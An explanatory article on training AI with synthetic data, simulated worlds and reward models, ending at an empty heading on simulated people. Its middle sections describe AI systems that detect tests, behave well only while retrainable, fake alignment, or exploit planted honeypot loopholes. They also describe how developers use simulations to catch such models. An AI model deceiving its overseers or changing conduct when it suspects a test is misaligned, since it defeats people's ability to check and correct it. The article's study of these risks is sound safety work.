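# Training AI on synthetic data: whether learned objectives match human preferences, whether skills carry over to the real world, and whether a model can tell it is in a simulation

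## What are synthetic data, reward models and simulated training worlds?

Synthetic data is training material produced wholly or partly by an AI model or a simulator, rather than recorded from people or the world. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots and software agents, turned to it because human data is scarce, slow to collect and expensive, and they now use it at every stage of training. It is also attractive for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want from them, because whoever writes the training material decides what the model learns about, including what it learns about good conduct.

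### How developers train a language model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. It gets most of its knowledge from pretraining. Developers start with an untrained network, run trillions of tokens through it, and repeatedly adjust its weights (internal numbers) to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six openly released models from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents this process in unusual detail. The team pretrained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. It generated roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens for its pretraining data.

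Midtraining continues next-token prediction on a smaller and more carefully chosen body of text. For the largest K2 model, the K2 Team used about 1.9 trillion tokens, weighted towards long documents, reasoning, code, instruction following and records of AI agents using tools. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that midtraining has no standard definition and uses the term for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically shorter than pretraining and longer than post-training. The size of midtraining relative to pretraining varies a lot. The K2 Team's midtraining was about an eighth the size of its pretraining, while *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on another open family of models, gives 100 billion tokens of midtraining after up to 5.9 trillion of pretraining, which is under 2%.

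Post-training takes a model that predicts text and trains it to perform tasks. Part of this is still imitation, in which developers collect demonstrations of good answers and train the model to reproduce them. The other part is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task without an answer to copy, a scorer rates its attempts, and the training algorithm makes the highly rated kinds of attempt more likely. The K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train five versions of its largest model, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and instruction following combined with knowing when to decline a question. It then merged the five sets of weights into one model and finished by training that model on demonstrations. Each stage starts from the previous stage's weights and can change them, so later training can undo what the model learned earlier.

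### Four forms of synthetic data

Some definitions of synthetic data are broader than others. Lambert's lecture *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods*, from a course on post-training, counts any training data generated at least partly by another AI model. *Best Practices and Lessons Learned on Synthetic Data* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses the term more broadly, for artificial data that mimics real-world patterns. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) covers simulators, which are programs that encode how a system behaves and run it, recording the results as data. The broader definition suits questions about simulated worlds better because the simulator may be a physics engine, a language model or a mixture of the two.

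Data also counts as synthetic when a model generated only part of it. To teach its models to read long documents, the K2 Team had an AI model write a question about a few passages of a real document and answer it from those passages, then trained on the question together with the whole document. The resulting 6.48 million conversations are synthetic by any of these definitions, although people wrote most of the text in them.

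Documents are the simplest form of synthetic data. A model writes or rewrites articles, textbook passages, stories or dialogues, and developers mix these with web pages for pretraining or midtraining. Developers can also generate documents in which AI systems behave well, a practice researchers call alignment pretraining.

Worked solutions show how to get from a question to an answer. For one science dataset, the K2 Team gave an AI "student" a problem and an AI "teacher" the reference answer. The teacher gave hints until it judged the student's answer correct. The team kept 565,699 of these dialogues, with the student's turns as the text to imitate. According to Lambert's chapter *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, AI has largely replaced human writers for this sort of material, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems. Datasets have also grown, from about 10 million tokens in Stanford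 Alpaca (2023), an early public set, to about 10 billion in OpenThoughts 3 (2025).

A preference judgement is a decision about which of two answers to the same request is better. Lambert estimates that a human judgement costs between one and ten dollars or more, and an AI judgement less than a cent. Even so, developers have gone less far in replacing people for this task, and the leading laboratories still treat their human judgements as a competitive asset. Lambert reports a rule of thumb that human judgements are noisy but have little bias, while AI judgements are consistent but pass systematic biases on to the models trained on them.

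Interactive environments are the most elaborate form, and one with invented people, records and tools is a simulated training world. The K2 Team built one that imitates a research community. Ten simulated researchers, each with a name, a temperament and a discipline, work through a public board of about 1,500 open problems. The first accepted paper on a problem closes it, so the researchers compete, but a jointly written paper earns a larger total payment, so they also cooperate. They buy and sell favours with coins and post to a social network full of simulated journalists and sceptics. One model, Kimi K3, plays every part, including the referee. The K2 models never acted in this world, but learned from about 35,000 records of it during midtraining.

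In other projects, the model being trained takes actions and the environment responds. This used to require working software behind every tool. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) proposes replacing that software with a language model that makes up the tools' responses.

### The refund assistant

Suppose a developer wants an assistant that handles refunds, and invents a shoe shop to train it in. The developer writes a returns policy (30 days, proof of purchase, a manager's approval above a certain sum), fills a database with made-up orders, and supplies tools to look up an order, pay a refund or pass the case to a person. One AI model writes the customers' messages, and another scores how well the assistant did. After many of these conversations, the developer sells the assistant to a real shoe shop, where it handles refunds for real customers.

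The example is close to current practice. *Salesforce Koa* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for customer service, sales and similar office work that the software company Salesforce trained only on public and synthetic data and then put into production. During training, a smaller helper model with fixed weights writes the customer's side of the conversation according to a persona, produces the tools' outputs when there is no real system to supply them, and judges the result.

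Each task comes with a numbered list of sub-questions, and the helper marks each one resolved or not resolved after reading the whole conversation. The score is the fraction resolved. To prevent unearned points, the score drops to zero if the assistant makes the same tool call twice in a row, and a question that depends on a customer's records counts as resolved only when the answer rests on a successful tool call. The model produces a small group of complete conversations for each task, and the algorithm compares their scores. It then makes conversations that outscore their group more likely and the rest less likely. If every conversation in a group earns the same score, the algorithm discards the group because there is no difference to learn from.

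Koa has an advantage over the shoe-shop assistant because, for the second stage of training, Chen and colleagues built its simulated conversations from the specifications of real Salesforce agents, with the same tools and conventions that the model would encounter in real use.

### Reward models, preferences and proxies

Unlike the helper that judges Koa, which follows written instructions, a reward model learns its standards from examples. Developers collect many pairs of answers, record which answer in each pair is preferred, and train a model to score answers so that the preferred one tends to score higher. A short formula converts the gap between two scores into the probability that one answer is preferred to the other. The trained model can then score millions of answers that nobody has judged, and those scores can be used as rewards in reinforcement learning.

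Take two replies to a customer whose boots have split. One looks up the order and explains that the refund will arrive in ten days. The other skips the lookup and warmly promises the money by tomorrow. If the judges tended to favour the warm reply, the reward model will too, and reinforcement learning will produce more promises. The customer's true preference is what she would judge better if informed, and once she knows that the shop has never paid a refund overnight, she would choose the first reply. (The shop has preferences of its own, which may conflict with hers. "True preferences" does not settle whose count for how much.)

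A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what someone wants. The reward model's score and Koa's share of resolved sub-questions are both proxies. Koa's two rules bring its proxy closer to what a business would want from a service agent, but a judge can still mark a question resolved when the assistant found the right record but misread it. How much this gap matters depends partly on optimisation pressure, meaning how hard the developer selects or trains for a high score. Thousands of rounds of reinforcement learning against the same scorer apply far more pressure than picking the better-scoring of two drafts.

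### Leaving the training world

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model trained on and those it meets in use. The simulated customers of the shoe shop might give their order number in the first message and say what they want. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments for AI agents, notes that real users are often vague rather than cooperative, and describes a progression from helpful simulated users to vague, emotional ones with lasting personalities. Engineers who train robots in simulators have long called this problem the sim-to-real gap. Liu and David trace it to simplifications in the simulators, which leave out friction, air resistance or sensor delays and produce data that is cleaner than reality and has few rare events. A model trained in such a simulator doesn't learn to handle what was left out.

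Transfer is how well a model performs real tasks after training on synthetic ones. It is easy to mistake success in another simulation for transfer. Chen and colleagues report that Koa completes 87% of the 97 tasks in a customer-management benchmark, against 79% for the model they started from. But a language model also plays the customers in that benchmark, and the tools read and write a mock database. The result shows that the training carried over to a different simulation, but not how well Koa performs with real people.

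A model's skills can also carry over to the real world while it pursues the wrong objective. The refund assistant might be fully able to find orders and apply the policy in the real shop, but still aim for whatever the simulated judge rewarded.

### What "recognising a simulation" can mean

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is, how it was trained and what situation it is in. Cotra, in *“Situational Awareness” Makes Measuring Safety Tricky*, a talk mostly about future models, also includes understanding the motives of the people who design and evaluate the model. Evaluation awareness is the narrower ability to recognize that the current situation is a test and not real use. A model could have a lot of situational awareness but little evaluation awareness. For example, the refund assistant might accurately describe how companies train assistants on invented customers but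 not know whether the customer now typing is one of them.

Claims that a model "recognises" a simulation conflate several abilities that require different evidence. The weakest is answering correctly when asked. To test this, a researcher shows the model a transcript, asks whether the customer was real or simulated, and counts how often the model is right. Success shows that the transcript contains clues and that the model can use them, but the question has already suggested that the customer might be simulated.

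A model may also raise the possibility that it is being tested without being asked. For example, halfway through a case, an assistant might write in its reply or working notes that the order numbers run in a suspiciously neat sequence and that this may be a test. This suspicion may not affect what the assistant does next.

Behaving differently because of recognizing a simulation matters most for safety, and neither of the other abilities shows that a model does this. Testing for it requires giving the assistant the same request in a convincing setting and in an obviously artificial one, and counting how often its conduct changes. Its conduct could change even if nothing it writes mentions tests. The change might be harmless, such as shorter apologies to simulated customers. Cotra worries about a model that behaves helpfully for as long as people could retrain it, and stops when it judges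 that they no longer can.

That possibility matters for honeypots, which are planted opportunities to misbehave that the developers know about and watch. In the shoe shop, a honeypot could be a refund tool that appears to accept any bank account and keep no log. The developers learn something valuable if the assistant leaves the tool alone because it would do so anywhere, but they learn very little about the real shop if it does so because the tool looked planted.

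Supporters of training on synthetic data argue that developers who control nearly everything a model learns can teach it the values they choose. They say developers can also catch misbehaviour before release, in a simulated world that the model has no good reason to doubt. *Alignment in the Age of Synthetic Data* (2024) makes this case. Critics reply that if a model trained this way can solve real problems, it should also be good at working out that its training world was artificial, as one argued in an online exchange in September 2024.

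## Why do some researchers want to train AI mostly on synthetic data?

The case for simulated training worlds is largely a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people at most intellectual work) to kill everyone. Two of its claims matter most here.

Yudkowsky argues that developers have to get alignment right on what he calls the first critical try. They can learn a lot from weak systems because people survive those systems' failures. But at some point they will run a system that could kill everyone if its goals are wrong, and a bad enough mistake with that system would leave nobody to learn from it. He thinks nearly all the danger comes from having no second try. With unlimited retries, he expects people would find out within a hundred years which ideas work.

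Yudkowsky also argues that alignment has to survive a large distribution shift. Nobody can train a system by letting it take lethal actions and penalizing them afterwards, so developers have to train it while it is too weak to do serious harm, and what it learns then has to hold once it is strong. A stronger system has options that the weaker one never had, and it may have new problems, such as deliberately behaving well to deceive its programmers. Yudkowsky grants that provoking such problems early, in the laboratory, would help. But developers would have to foresee all the really dangerous ones, produce them in the right form, and find solutions that still worked later.

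He says in an aside that a much smarter system would be especially hard to contain if it had read terabytes of internet text. The alternative he mentions is somehow keeping it ignorant of where its code and training environments came from. He doesn't pursue that idea, but others have.

### Cannell's fantasy worlds

In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, Jacob Cannell (2022) proposes testing AGI in simulation, as engineers already do with cars and nuclear weapons. A "simbox" (simulation sandbox) is an artificial world that contains a small society of AI agents and reveals nothing to them about the world outside. He wants to use it to compare the architectures and learning rules that produce minds. Most of the minds that develop inside would stay there.

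Cannell expects any capable learner to begin by seeking influence over its own future, since that is useful for almost any goal. As it learns to predict those around it, it also learns what they want. In a good design, their wants gradually replace the agent's own drive for influence, so that by adulthood it acts for others. He compares this to selfish children growing into altruistic adults. The switch is hard to time, because switching too early may leave the agent knowing too little about the world and the other minds in it, while switching too late may produce a powerful selfish agent.

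To test a design, developers steer agents into situations where their choices greatly affect others. Panels of people watch and score the choices, and can also inspect the agents' past and present thoughts. Narrow AI models learn to predict the panels' scores, which makes judging cheaper. None of the scores go back into the simulation, so an agent can't learn to please its judges. That removes one route to deception, but developers still keep only the designs that score well. Over many generations, this selects for whatever impresses the judges, though with weaker optimisation pressure than training the agents on the scores would apply.

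In the last test, one agent wins enough power to rule its world. It must then either sacrifice its life to resurrect and permanently empower all the other agents, or keep its power and leave them dead. Developers could also copy the losing agents out of several parallel worlds and ask them which winner's world they would prefer to live in.

All of this depends on the agents not suspecting that they are in a simulation. Cannell's agents would lack the concepts needed to form that suspicion, such as "computation" and "simulation", and their senses would suit only their own world's physics. He doesn't propose to fool a system that has read the internet, because he thinks it could be hard to contain, and its awareness of the simulation could spoil the test even if it were contained. He asks the reader to imagine a genius like Einstein growing up in a village around 400 BCE, who would at best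 become a philosopher like Plato and more likely a farmer.

A world without technology can't test how an agent handles technology, so magic takes its place. Magic gives agents a hard intellectual puzzle that they have practical reasons to solve. It can also include counterparts to nuclear weapons or to uploading a mind, and it compresses a long technological history into a short one. What it leaves out is anything resembling a computer. (Religion is a harder design problem, because agents who expect judgement after death have a selfish reason to behave well.)

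Cannell thinks that using simboxes could add little to the cost of developing an advanced AI system. Most of that cost is salaries and the many exploratory training runs. A company that would need N runs outside simboxes could instead do those N runs inside them, then one more outside. If N is 20, the extra run adds 5%. This estimate assumes that developers learn as much about building a useful product from a run in a simulated world of villages and spells as from a run on real data, which seems doubtful for a company selling a coding assistant.

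The system that passes the test also differs from the one the company releases. The altruistic agent in the simbox doesn't know that computers exist. The released system has the same design but new training, and it knows about computers, AI companies and its own developers. This is very close to the distribution shift that Yudkowsky described. Cannell hopes to address it by testing designs at many sizes, up to slightly beyond human ability in some respects, and fitting trends that predict how alignment changes with scale. Such trends could predict the effects of greater ability, but it's much less clear that they would predict the effects of the change in what the system knows.

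### Millidge's almost-real world

Beren Millidge thought synthetic training data didn't need to be as far from reality as a fantasy world. In *Alignment in the Age of Synthetic Data*, published in May 2024, he described a commercial trend of developers using large models to write training text for smaller ones. He expected that models would eventually learn nearly everything from a carefully ordered synthetic curriculum. They would rarely see human data, except perhaps in a final "sim-to-real" stage to get them used to the real world. Developers, who can already inspect a model's weights, would then also control everything it learns from.

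Developers can use that control to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the knowledge stays in the weights, and users find prompts (jailbreaks) that extract it. Millidge argues that if a model never saw the material, users can't extract it. Someone could add it with further training, but only if they already had it. Yudkowsky argues, however, that the best methods for solving wanted problems also tend to solve unwanted ones, much as any system that can drive red cars can drive blue ones. A model with a thorough grasp of chemistry might therefore rediscover some of what its developers removed. Leaving material out probably works better for specific recipes than for things a good scientist could derive.

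Developers could also write large sets of examples that show the values they want in many circumstances, test how a model applies those values in new situations, and revise the examples. Millidge suggests that nobody could talk such a model into different values, because it couldn't represent any others. But a model that deals with real customers would probably need to represent other values, because customers hold many different ones and will describe them.

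His most distinctive proposal is to test the model by training it in a simulated world almost identical to ours, with a few deliberate differences in what it can get away with. The simulation might include a software vulnerability that programmers have patched in reality. Simulated companies that make peptides (short chains of the building blocks of proteins) might fill any order, whereas real ones run more checks. The training text might claim that certain methods for reading a model's internal workings fail, when they actually work. In the refund assistant's shoe shop, the simulated bank might pay out to any account, while the real bank checks the name.

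These false loopholes are honeypots, and they look less out of place than an ordinary planted temptation because the model has believed in them since early in training. Developers also know where to look for attempts to exploit them, and those attempts would fail in the real world. Millidge compares the model to someone who has to deceive an adversary who can read his thoughts and has controlled everything he ever learned.

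A model can't do useful work while holding false beliefs about banks and software, so developers have to correct them in a sim-to-real stage before release. The corrections change the weights and may also show the model that its earlier world was false. Developers would therefore get their best evidence from a version of the model that they don't release.

### Noosphere89's many tries

In *My disagreements with "AGI ruin"*, the pseudonymous Noosphere89 (2024) used these ideas to reply directly to Yudkowsky. The post appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write. It quotes Millidge's passage on simulated worlds at length and concludes that Yudkowsky's claim about the first critical try is wrong. If honeypots are practically indistinguishable from reality, a model that tries to deceive people or gain power can't know whether it is in a test, so developers can catch it,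 start again and try something else.

In the discussion below the post, Noosphere89 described this as changing a one-shot problem in the real world into a many-shot problem in simulation. Somebody still has to solve the problem, but repeated attempts make that much easier. Suppose a misaligned model takes any given bait one time in ten. If the baits are independent, the chance that it takes at least one of fifty is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. But if the model takes bait only when it is confident that the opportunity is real, its fifty refusals all have the same cause, and the fiftieth test adds little to the first. The many-shot argument therefore depends on how hard it is for the model to tell that it is in a simulation.

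Noosphere89 would prefer not to rely on catching misaligned models at all. If training had already produced one, developers would have to take drastic steps such as wiping it and starting over. The main purpose of synthetic data is to shape the model's values before that can happen, and Noosphere89 gave a four-step plan:

1. Create reasonably large datasets that record what people value in many situations.
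2. Use a reward model to select the best of this data.
3. Train on the selected data before the model is able to conceive of deceptive alignment, which means behaving well during training to protect goals its developers don't share.
4. Repeat until the training data runs out.

Most developers teach good conduct mainly in post-training, when the model already knows a great deal about the world, including deception. Noosphere89 wants to begin much earlier. The second step uses human data that a reward model has classified as good, so the plan isn't purely synthetic. Any bias in that reward model would reach the new model when training can influence it most. A commenter asked how developers would know when a model can first conceive of deceptive alignment, and Noosphere89 replied in the thread but gave no way to measure this.

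Noosphere89 suggested that data about values should make up at least 0.1 to 1% of the training set, and that real-world data might make up as little as 0.1%. In a pretraining run of 20 trillion tokens, that means at least 20 to 200 billion tokens on values and as few as 20 billion from the real world. Neither figure comes from an experiment. The argument relies heavily on the share of real-world data being small, because Noosphere89 thinks a model trained almost entirely on synthetic data has no reason to single out the idea that its world is artificial.

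Noosphere89 responds to Yudkowsky's claim about distribution shift by arguing that good values should generalise further than skills, partly because judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about.

### Whether companies would do it properly

Several commenters liked the idea in principle but doubted that anyone would carry it out. One said the honeypots would have to be so convincing that an AGI doing research in its developer's data centres and giving strategic advice to the President would still think that all of this could be a test. That seemed to the commenter like far more work than companies racing each other and China would do. Another compared the idea to *The Truman Show*, the film about a man who unknowingly lives on a television set, and said that to fool a mind as intelligent as their own, the designers would have to think of everything it might think of.

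Noosphere89 replied that the simulation doesn't have to be especially realistic. The man in the film had ordinary human senses and a human past, whereas a model raised on synthetic data has no other world to compare with its own. This reply is most convincing early in training and weaker once the model has to do research in a real data centre, because by then the developers have had to teach it about the real world.

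On competition, Noosphere89 argued that synthetic data has a low alignment tax, which is the extra cost or lost performance that comes with making a system safe. Companies want synthetic data anyway because it makes models more capable, particularly in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. The same tools could produce data about values. That is a good reason to expect cheap values data, but it doesn't do much for honeypots, since an elaborate false world with consistent banks, laboratories and security flaws adds little to a model's test scores. Noosphere89 conceded that racing companies would skip precautions, and guessed that alignment would succeed with a probability of 20 to 50% even if they behaved badly. (Noosphere89 called those odds unacceptably low.)

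Competition also affects what a company does after a honeypot catches a model misbehaving. One commenter expected companies in a hurry to patch the problem by training against the behaviour they had caught, or by telling the model more clearly not to do it. Noosphere89 agreed that the temptation would be strong. Patching undermines the many-shot argument because a developer who trains a model against each bait it takes may end up with a model that is good at avoiding bait, which later tests can't easily distinguish from a model with better values.

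Training in synthetic worlds can't replace other safety measures, because it does nothing about developers who choose not to use it. A commenter who accepted the rest of the argument thought that it offered safety only for a limited time, since it applies to responsible developers with good security. This commenter guessed that the large companies would reach AGI one to four years before openly available models did, after which someone with bad intentions could run an AGI at home. Yudkowsky had similarly estimated that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too. Noosphere89 acknowledged that misuse was a problem, but expected the cost of energy to keep the large companies far ahead, and said that the post was about misalignment. The commenter wanted to use the time before open models caught up to prepare, for example by monitoring wastewater for disease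 and installing germ-killing ultraviolet lamps in public spaces.

### Realism against containment

A reviewer who saw real promise in Cannell's proposal argued that a test of alignment has to resemble reality closely enough to predict behaviour there, but that every realistic detail may help an AI understand its situation or escape. A small simulated village might be enough to expose a psychopath, but testing how an agent treats people outside its own group takes a larger society and more computing power. An agent in a world with little to gain may also be less ambitious than it would be in ours. If the world appears to offer a planet's worth of resources, the agent may try to use them, and the researchers would then have to shut down the simulation or let the agent discover that it is in one.

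Cannell replied that testing alignment shouldn't need more realism than producing intelligence does. In both cases, most of the computing power goes to the minds. The scenery takes little, as video games with vast generated universes show. Large populations also take little extra computing power. Cannell argues that today's chips have little memory relative to their speed, so the efficient way to use them is to run many agents at once that share most of their weights. He would also give the simulated world a physics in which minds are separate from matter, so that no agent could build a computer, whatever its resources.

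The reviewer remained sceptical about the cost. Cannell's answer also addresses the size of a simulated world better than its content. Agents that share most of their weights may not be diverse enough to show how a system treats strangers, and Cannell warns that too much sharing produces a hive mind. Millidge's almost-real world would give better evidence about how a model would behave in ours, but the model would also learn much more about our world from it.

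### How synthetic is training in 2026?

Millidge expected many models to learn from large proportions of synthetic data, or from synthetic data alone, within a few years. Vintage Data's *Synthetic pretraining* (2026) says that language model training is now switching to synthetic data, with sources growing towards a trillion tokens. Published recipes are more mixed. The K2 Team comes closest to a synthetic majority. It generated about two-thirds as many synthetic tokens as the total it used to pretrain its largest model, although teams sometimes leave out some of the data they generate or train on it more than once.

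About 40% of the training data for Microsoft's Phi-4, a fairly small model from 2024, was synthetic. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), by contrast, describes a much larger model pretrained on 30 trillion tokens of human-generated data. The team used no text from language models in pretraining and tried to remove AI-generated pages from the data it collected, because it thinks abilities copied from other models are less robust and harder to steer. It says the model is competitive with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 on a wide range of benchmarks. Developers can evidently still build a capable model without synthetic pretraining data, though Microsoft AI later trained this one with thousands of steps of reinforcement learning.

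NVIDIA (2026) describes the training data for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, an open model from August 2026, in enough detail to show what "synthetic" usually means. The model was pretrained on more than 20 trillion tokens. The synthetic datasets with a stated size total less than 2 trillion, under a tenth of that, though many others have no stated size. The three largest, about 1.2 trillion tokens together, consist of web pages from the public archive Common Crawl that other models rephrased, translated or cleaned up. A model trained on reworded web pages still learns about computers, laboratories and AI companies, so such data may well improve its skills but doesn't shelter it from that knowledge in the way Millidge described.

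Little of the listed data is openly about values. Two of the datasets build on *Moral Stories* and *Social Chemistry*, public collections about everyday morality, and they total about 340 million tokens. That is less than 0.002% of the run, whereas Noosphere89's minimum would be 20 billion tokens. (Other datasets surely touch on values in passing.)

The companies with the strongest models don't publish comparable lists, so outsiders can't tell whether frontier training is mostly synthetic. But the open recipes show that developers have less control over synthetic data than Millidge's argument assumes. NVIDIA found that some of the models it used to generate post-training data occasionally favoured particular political entities or promoted nationalist narratives. It removed those samples with keyword and pattern filters, which catch only wording that someone thought to look for.

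## Does skill learned on synthetic data carry over to real problems?

The proposals by Millidge and Noosphere89 both depend on whether a model trained mostly on synthetic data can do real work well. If it can't, no company will sell it, and its good conduct in a simulated world won't matter much. Robotics has the longest record of transferring skills from synthetic data to real tasks, and the clearest evidence, because researchers can count how often a robot picks up a real object.

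### Robots trained in simulators

A robot trained in one fixed simulator tends to depend on that simulator's quirks, such as the exact colour of a table. Domain randomisation prevents this by drawing new lighting, colours and camera positions for each training example from ranges that engineers set. It can also vary weight and friction. The model can't rely on details that keep changing, so it has to use what stays the same, such as the shape of an object. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) argues that, with enough variety, reality may look to the model like one more variation.

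They tested this by training a network to locate geometric blocks on a table. The simulated scenes were unrealistic, with random colours, gradients and checks on every surface, and up to ten other objects cluttered the table. On 480 real webcam images, the network's average error in locating the blocks was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. That was still accurate enough to guide a robot arm grasping objects in clutter. For this skill at least, Noosphere89 was right that a simulation doesn't have to be especially realistic.

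Skipping the randomisation can make a network fail on real data. In one experiment in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), engineers trained networks on simulated images to estimate which way a cube was facing. Randomisation raised the average error on simulated images from about 4° to 6.5°, but cut the error on real images from about 129° to 7.8°. A developer who looked only at simulated results would have chosen the network that failed on real images.

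The same project automated the choice of ranges. Training began in a single environment, and the ranges widened as the model learned to cope. The engineers compared this with ranges picked by hand, on a task in which a robot hand turns a block to one target position after another, up to 50 in a row. After equal training time, the two methods did about equally well in simulation, averaging 40.5 successes in a row with automatic ranges and 42.5 with hand-picked ones. On the real hand they averaged 13.3 and 2.7. The longest and most varied run reached 32. (These real averages come from only ten trials each.)

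Wider ranges help only if real conditions fall inside them. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) notes that this is why engineers usually calibrate the simulator against the physical system first. Extra width also stops helping at some point. In one *AffordSim* (2026) test, a robot had to put a banana on a plate, with the objects placed inside a 10 cm window. The strongest model succeeded in three of ten real trials after training on a window of the same size, five after training on a 20 cm window and four after training on a 30 cm window. The difference between five and four could easily be chance, and the wider windows also came with more demonstrations.

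### What simulation-trained robots can do now

Recent systems do much harder things than locating blocks. *VIRAL* (Xue, Ben and colleagues, 2025) trained a humanoid robot entirely in simulation to walk between two tables, put down one object, pick up another and turn around. A teacher model first learned the task using the exact position of everything in the simulator. A student model then learned to copy the teacher using only a camera and the robot's joint readings. On the real robot, the student succeeded in 54 of 59 consecutive trials (92%). When people controlled the robot remotely, an expert with over 1,000 hours of practice succeeded every time, and a person with about an hour's practice succeeded 73% of the time. The humanoid in *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025), also trained in simulation, opens real doors up to 31.7% faster than people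 operating the same robot remotely.

Training in simulation can also beat training on real data. *MolmoB0T* (2026) describes a robot model from the research institute Ai2 whose robot data consists of 1.7 million simulated demonstrations. In 120 real pick-and-place trials per model, it succeeded 79.2% of the time, compared with 39.2% for π0.5, a leading open model trained on more than 10,000 hours of real-world data. However, Ai2's model didn't learn only from synthetic data. It was built on a model that had already learned from a large collection of images and text, and the team froze the part that processes images so that it wouldn't adapt to the simulator. It also opened doors in only two of nine trials, though hardware faults interfered.

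Since that comparison involved different models and very different amounts of data, it doesn't show whether a simulated demonstration is as useful as a real one. *Zero-HLM* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made a more direct comparison. The team scanned a real room with a smartphone, rebuilt it in a simulator, and recorded 15 demonstrations per task in the simulated room. Software then generated many more by varying these. The team trained the same model on either 100 simulated or 100 real demonstrations per task and tested both versions on a physical humanoid. The version trained on simulated data succeeded in 26 of 60 trials and the version trained on real data in 28, which is about the same.

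With 800 simulated demonstrations per task, the model succeeded 40 times out of 60. Yang and colleagues report a 20-point advantage over real data, which therefore comes from using eight times as much data. This is still a fair argument for simulation, since the extra demonstrations needed computers but no additional human operator.

A model trained on 800 simulated and 100 real demonstrations per task succeeded in 32 of 60 trials, fewer than with the simulated data alone. In a smaller experiment to find out why, Yang and colleagues kept the simulated movements but replaced the simulated camera images with real ones. Successes rose from six in ten trials to all ten. The movements had apparently transferred well, and the remaining visual differences between simulation and reality had held the mixture back.

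### Synthetic text in pretraining

For language models, the closest equivalent is to vary the share of synthetic text in pretraining and measure how well the model predicts real text. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models this way in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. The models had up to 3 billion parameters and were trained on up to 200 billion tokens. The researchers mixed ordinary web pages with one of three kinds of synthetic text, all written by a fairly small language model: web pages rewritten in clear prose, web pages rewritten as questions and answers, and new textbook chapters generated from a few keywords.

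The measure was loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next token. Training on rewritten pages alone was no faster than training on the original web text. But when the training set was large, models trained on a mixture of one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster. Training on textbook chapters alone gave notably worse results than training on web text.

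Kang and colleagues then trained about 400 more models to find the best proportions:

| Synthetic text | Best share of the training data |
|---|---|
| Pages rewritten in clear prose | About 30% at every scale tested |
| Pages rewritten as questions and answers | About 50% for small runs, falling towards 30% for larger ones |
| New textbook chapters | Often under 5% for small runs, rising with scale |

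Among the models that did the rewriting, one with 8 billion parameters produced better training text than one with 3 billion. Using a 70-billion-parameter model brought no further improvement, and for clear prose it made the results worse. This is some evidence against Millidge's picture of ever larger models writing an ever better curriculum.

The results are even harder to reconcile with Noosphere89's suggestion that real-world data could make up as little as 0.1% of training. Kang and colleagues' closest test used 100% synthetic data, and none of the three kinds of synthetic text had a clear advantage over web text. However, their test text was general English and left out mathematics and code, where developers report some of the largest benefits from synthetic data. The models were also small, and loss is only a rough guide to performance on tasks. The K2 Team made far heavier use of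 synthetic data in a much larger model, so the 30% figure is better read as a finding about reworded web pages than as a limit on synthetic data in general.

### Model collapse

Kang and colleagues trained each model once. When developers instead train a series of models, each on the previous one's output, errors can accumulate, which researchers call model collapse. Its main symptom is the loss of rare cases, and a very simple model is enough to show why.

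Suppose the real data follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with variance σ², which measures how spread out the values are. The first "model" is a bell curve fitted to 100 real values. Each later model is fitted to 100 values drawn from the one before, after which the old values are thrown away. Maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method, picks the curve that makes the sample most probable. For a bell curve with n sample values, this means using the sample's own average x̄ and the variance

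σ̂² = (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − x̄)².

This estimate tends to be slightly too small because the average x̄ comes from the same sample, so the values lie closer to it than to the true centre. Its expected value is (1 − 1/n)σ², which for n = 100 is 99% of the previous generation's variance. After 100 generations, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original. A typical run ends up lower, at around 13%, because a few runs that stay wide pull up the average.

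In the original distribution, about one value in 370 lies more than three standard deviations from the centre. In a curve with the same centre but 37% of the variance, a value that far out turns up about once in 1.4 million draws. A sample of 100 will usually contain no such value, so the next model has no examples to relearn from. A language model is much more complicated, but it has the same problem with anything that seldom appears in the generated text. In the refund assistant's shoe shop, the rare case might be a widow asking to return boots that her husband ordered before he died.

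The usual reply is that developers can keep the old data. Suppose each generation adds its 100 new values to a pool that still contains the original real ones, and the next model is fitted to the whole pool. The expected loss of variance at generation k is 1/(100k²) of what remains: 1% in the first generation, 0.25% in the second, and one part in a million by the hundredth. These losses shrink fast enough that the expected variance never falls below about 98.4% of the original, even though only 1% of the pool is real by the hundredth generation.

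This argument holds only if developers keep the real data and add new data to it. It doesn't apply if they replace real text with synthetic text, or if they collect a fresh copy of the web after AI-written pages have gradually taken it over. Adding to the real data also can't restore anything missing from the original sample.

Evidence from actual language models is mixed. Kang and colleagues cite a finding by Dohmatob and colleagues that even 1% synthetic data could cause collapse in a small model trained on children's stories. In their own runs, rewritten web pages caused no such damage at foreseeable scales, but generated textbook chapters produced some of the predicted decline. A plausible reason is that a rewritten page starts from a whole real document and can keep its unusual facts, whereas a textbook chapter starts from a few keywords and the model has to supply the rest. These runs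 covered only one round of training, so they don't show what would happen after repeated rounds.

### Simulated people

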